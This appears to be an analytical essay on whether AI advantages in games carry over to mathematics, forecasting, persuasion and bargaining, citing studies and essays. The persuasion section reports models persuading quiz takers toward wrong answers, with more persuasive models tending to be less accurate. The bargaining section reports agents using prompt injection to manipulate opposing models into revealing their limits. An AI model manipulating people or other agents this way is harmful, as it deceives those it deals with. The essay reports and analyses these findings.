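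A reasoner can easily keep a hypothesis in mind without knowing whether it is true. DeepStack's list of possible poker hands always included the one its opponent held, but the list didn't show which one that was. To act on a theory, a reasoner needs evidence that favours it over its rivals, and three frames of an apple contain almost no such evidence for relativity. Yudkowsky's broader point may still be right, since scientists have far more data than three frames and may be missing a great deal in it.

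### Other limits on what intelligence can do

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else the task needs. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

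Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence wouldn't help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails, so even a powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can.

Amodei expects many of these limits to loosen with time, because an intelligent system can invent new ways to collect data. In biology, he thinks having more talented researchers could speed up major discoveries at least tenfold. One of his examples is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He keeps the same basic picture in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word.

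Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters little in most real work. In many other areas, they think, the outcome is partly random and people already predict or influence it about as well as anyone could. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, though they are unsure how to count minor human failings such as poor calibration or impatience.

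Speed only partly explains AI's wins in board games. The Go program KataGo is superhuman even with very little search, so its advantage during a game comes mostly from judging positions well. Speed mattered during training, when KataGo played far more games against itself than a person could play in a lifetime.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) accepts that some error is irreducible but says there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. It points out that someone in the 1980s might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Superforecasters then did better, and teams of forecasters with better tools did better still. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that speed didn't limit people's ability to predict protein shapes. Accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

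The same essay says that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing. But its evidence on forecasting was that language models had passed the median member of the public, whereas the prediction was about trained humans. AI systems have since drawn level with superforecasters, but it would take a clear and lasting lead to refute the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed the emphasis of their argument more than its content. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still holds that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction, where people are already close to the limit. He adds that people are limited mostly by their learning and tools rather than their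 biology, so better AI makes its users more capable too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that, on this view, AI cannot overtake people by definition, since every improvement in the machine also counts for the human. In chess, players with computers beat computers alone for some years, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped.

### When should an advantage carry over?

Designers of game programs have often claimed that their methods would be useful elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm described Libratus's techniques as largely independent of poker and applicable to other strategic situations with hidden information, which would include negotiation and security. Moravčík and colleagues suggested using their methods to defend strategic resources and choose medical treatments.

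Security provides a precedent for using game strategy outside games. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols so that attackers couldn't predict them, much as a poker player randomises bluffs. But unlike poker players, who know from the rules what each result is worth, the airport's police had to estimate how bad each possible attack would be. The quality of ARMOR's schedule depends on those estimates, and attacks are too rare to test them.

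A method can therefore carry over even if the level of performance doesn't. To see how much a better reasoner could gain, let H be the average error people make on some task. Let R be the error of a perfect reasoner with the same facts, and F the error of a perfect reasoner who also has every relevant fact that anybody holds. Then

H = F + (R − F) + (H − R)

Suppose half of all used cars have a hidden fault that only the seller knows about. Faulty cars have an 80% chance of breaking down within a year and sound ones have a 20% chance. A trusting buyer gives every car a 20% chance, for an average Brier score of 0.34. A perfect reasoner who can't tell the cars apart says 50% and scores 0.25. The seller, who can, scores 0.16. So

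0.34 = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09

The first term is chance, the second is the seller's private knowledge, and the third is the buyer's poor reasoning. However intelligent a buyer is, it can't get below 0.25 without learning something new, perhaps by paying a mechanic or noticing which sellers refuse to give a guarantee.

The three essays disagree about the size of these terms. Narayanan and Kapoor think that H − R is close to zero in forecasting and persuasion. Yudkowsky thinks it is enormous in physics. Amodei thinks it varies by field, and that a capable AI can also reduce R by collecting more facts.

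A large H − R helps a program only if it can learn the better reasoning. It learns fastest with an accurate simulator or some other quick and reliable check on its answers. Sokota and colleagues' method for Stratego, for example, depends on a perfect simulator of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently past programs learned. Developers have the same disagreement about automating AI research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes the former governance researcher Tom Reed, who thinks that skills such as designing experiments require real-world experience. Others expect spending to overcome the shortage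 of data.

The equation also assumes that other people don't react. But they can change their behaviour, hide more information or refuse to take part, so an advantage may shrink once they notice it. The table roughly compares how these conditions apply.

| Domain | Feedback for learning | Private facts | Others' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fast and exact | None | Opponent can adapt |
| Stratego | Fast and exact | Both players, equally | Opponent can adapt |
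| Mathematics | Exact, if a computer checks the proof | None | No opponent |
| Forecasting | Slow, since events have to happen | Insiders | Usually none |
| Trading | Fast but very noisy | Insiders and other traders | Can adapt or refuse |
| Persuasion | Fast for opinions, slow for costly actions | The listener | Can adapt or refuse |
| Bargaining | Fast for the price, slow for whether the deal was good | Both sides | Can adapt or refuse |

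### Mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis."

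This result counts as reasoning by the test used for games, because anyone with the same published mathematics and unlimited computing power could have found the proof. Weak opposition doesn't explain it, since leading mathematicians had worked on the problem for over 160 years. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof is better evidence about Claude working with an expert than about Claude alone.

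AI systems have had other successes like this one. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reported that the start-up Physical Superintelligence ran an unreleased Anthropic model on a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, which had been open since 2008. On the third day, the system had a complete proof, which Lean accepted.

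These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people are near the limit in most intellectual work. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Proofs this difficult make the exception for mathematics look much wider. But they also fit his claim that AI does best where somebody can verify the answer, and few decisions in business or politics can be checked the way Lean checks a proof.

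### Persuasion

Persuasion has no formal winner as a game does, but researchers can measure it by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence (2025), in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

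The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, and models that made more checkable claims generally persuaded more people. The density of claims accounted for a little under half of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. This doesn't prove that the facts themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use more facts can also make a model sound more confident or write longer messages. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, with tone and length held constant, would be a better test.

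If facts do explain the effect, the models' advantage comes mainly from quickly recalling a lot of public information. A campaigner with a research team could find the same facts, but not within seconds for any of 707 issues. The models' claims were also often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of them and found that the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A listener who can't check a claim during the conversation is a weak opponent in that respect.

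Their study compared models only with one another. Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders (2025), which Clark also discusses, compared a model directly with humans. People took a quiz for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to talk them into particular answers. Claude succeeded more often, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong, and the people it misled earned less.

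The quiz takers didn't knowingly act against their interests, because they thought they were choosing the right answer and had little way to check. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it seems. They had complained that tests of persuasion usually put little or nothing at stake for the listener. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained salespeople or negotiators, so weak opposition may account for part of Claude's lead. The experiment also kept people in the conversation, whereas a voter can leave.

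### Bargaining

In bargaining, much of what a negotiator wants to know is known only to the other side. Suppose a seller has an object that is worthless to her, and the buyer values it at anything from $0 to $100, with all amounts equally likely. She names one price, and he accepts or refuses. A careless seller who asks $80 sells one time in five and averages $16. The best price is $50, which sells half the time and averages $25. If she knew his valuation, she could ask for almost exactly that and average nearly $50. Better reasoning therefore earns her an average of $9 more, and knowing his valuation would add nearly $25 to that.

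However clever the seller is, she can earn at most $25 on average against a buyer who makes no mistakes. If her own valuation is also private, both sides can lose. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. When both valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the best procedure achieves about 84% of the possible gains.

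Real buyers make mistakes, including revealing how much they would pay. Advancing AI Negotiations (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that people had instructed. Warm agents did well overall, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some agents used prompt injection, putting instructions in a message to manipulate the other model. An agent that gets its opponent to disclose a limit turns a reasoning advantage into an information advantage, but only while the opponent is that easy to fool.

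Stronger models do seem to get better deals from weaker ones. In The Automated but Risky Game (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models buy and sell consumer goods for imaginary customers. Some models got much better terms than others, and some weaker ones overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, some represented by the larger model Opus and others by the smaller Haiku. Opus got better results, and the employees with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage.

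These experiments are good evidence that capability matters in bargaining between machines. They are much weaker evidence of how a strong model would do against an expert human negotiator, because a model that overspends its budget is a weak opponent. They also mostly involve single deals. A poker program doesn't need its opponents to come back, but a buyer who discovers that an agent always gets the better deal may look for another seller.

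### Mistakes in both directions

People who dismiss a win because the opponents were weak can miss a real ability. DeepStack's opponents were mostly weak, but within weeks another poker program, Libratus, beat heads-up specialists. People had made similar mistakes about chess computers earlier. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. But in 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch in 1997.

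In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that sceptics keep promising to reconsider when AI does some further thing, then name another once it does. The complaint is fair when somebody had called the task a decisive test beforehand. But new evidence can also show that a test was flawed. For example, Grok 4 came third in the Kaggle poker contest, but that result looks much less impressive because it also lost heavily to a near-equilibrium program.

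Predictions of dominance can also fail because they infer the future of a whole job from one of its tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, whose work includes more than reading scans. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. The increase doesn't show that AI reads scans badly, and cheaper scans may have contributed to it by raising demand.

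Medicine has better examples of missing information. A brilliant system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but nobody could be sure from existing data that the drug was safe. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Forecasters and traders also lack information when the decisive facts are private, as the date of the raid on Venezuela was.

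An AI can try to obtain the missing facts, as Amodei expects it to do in biology, where it could run experiments and invent new instruments. This should work better in science than in bargaining or war, where opponents who learn that an AI is good at reading them can say less, bring in an AI of their own or refuse to negotiate.
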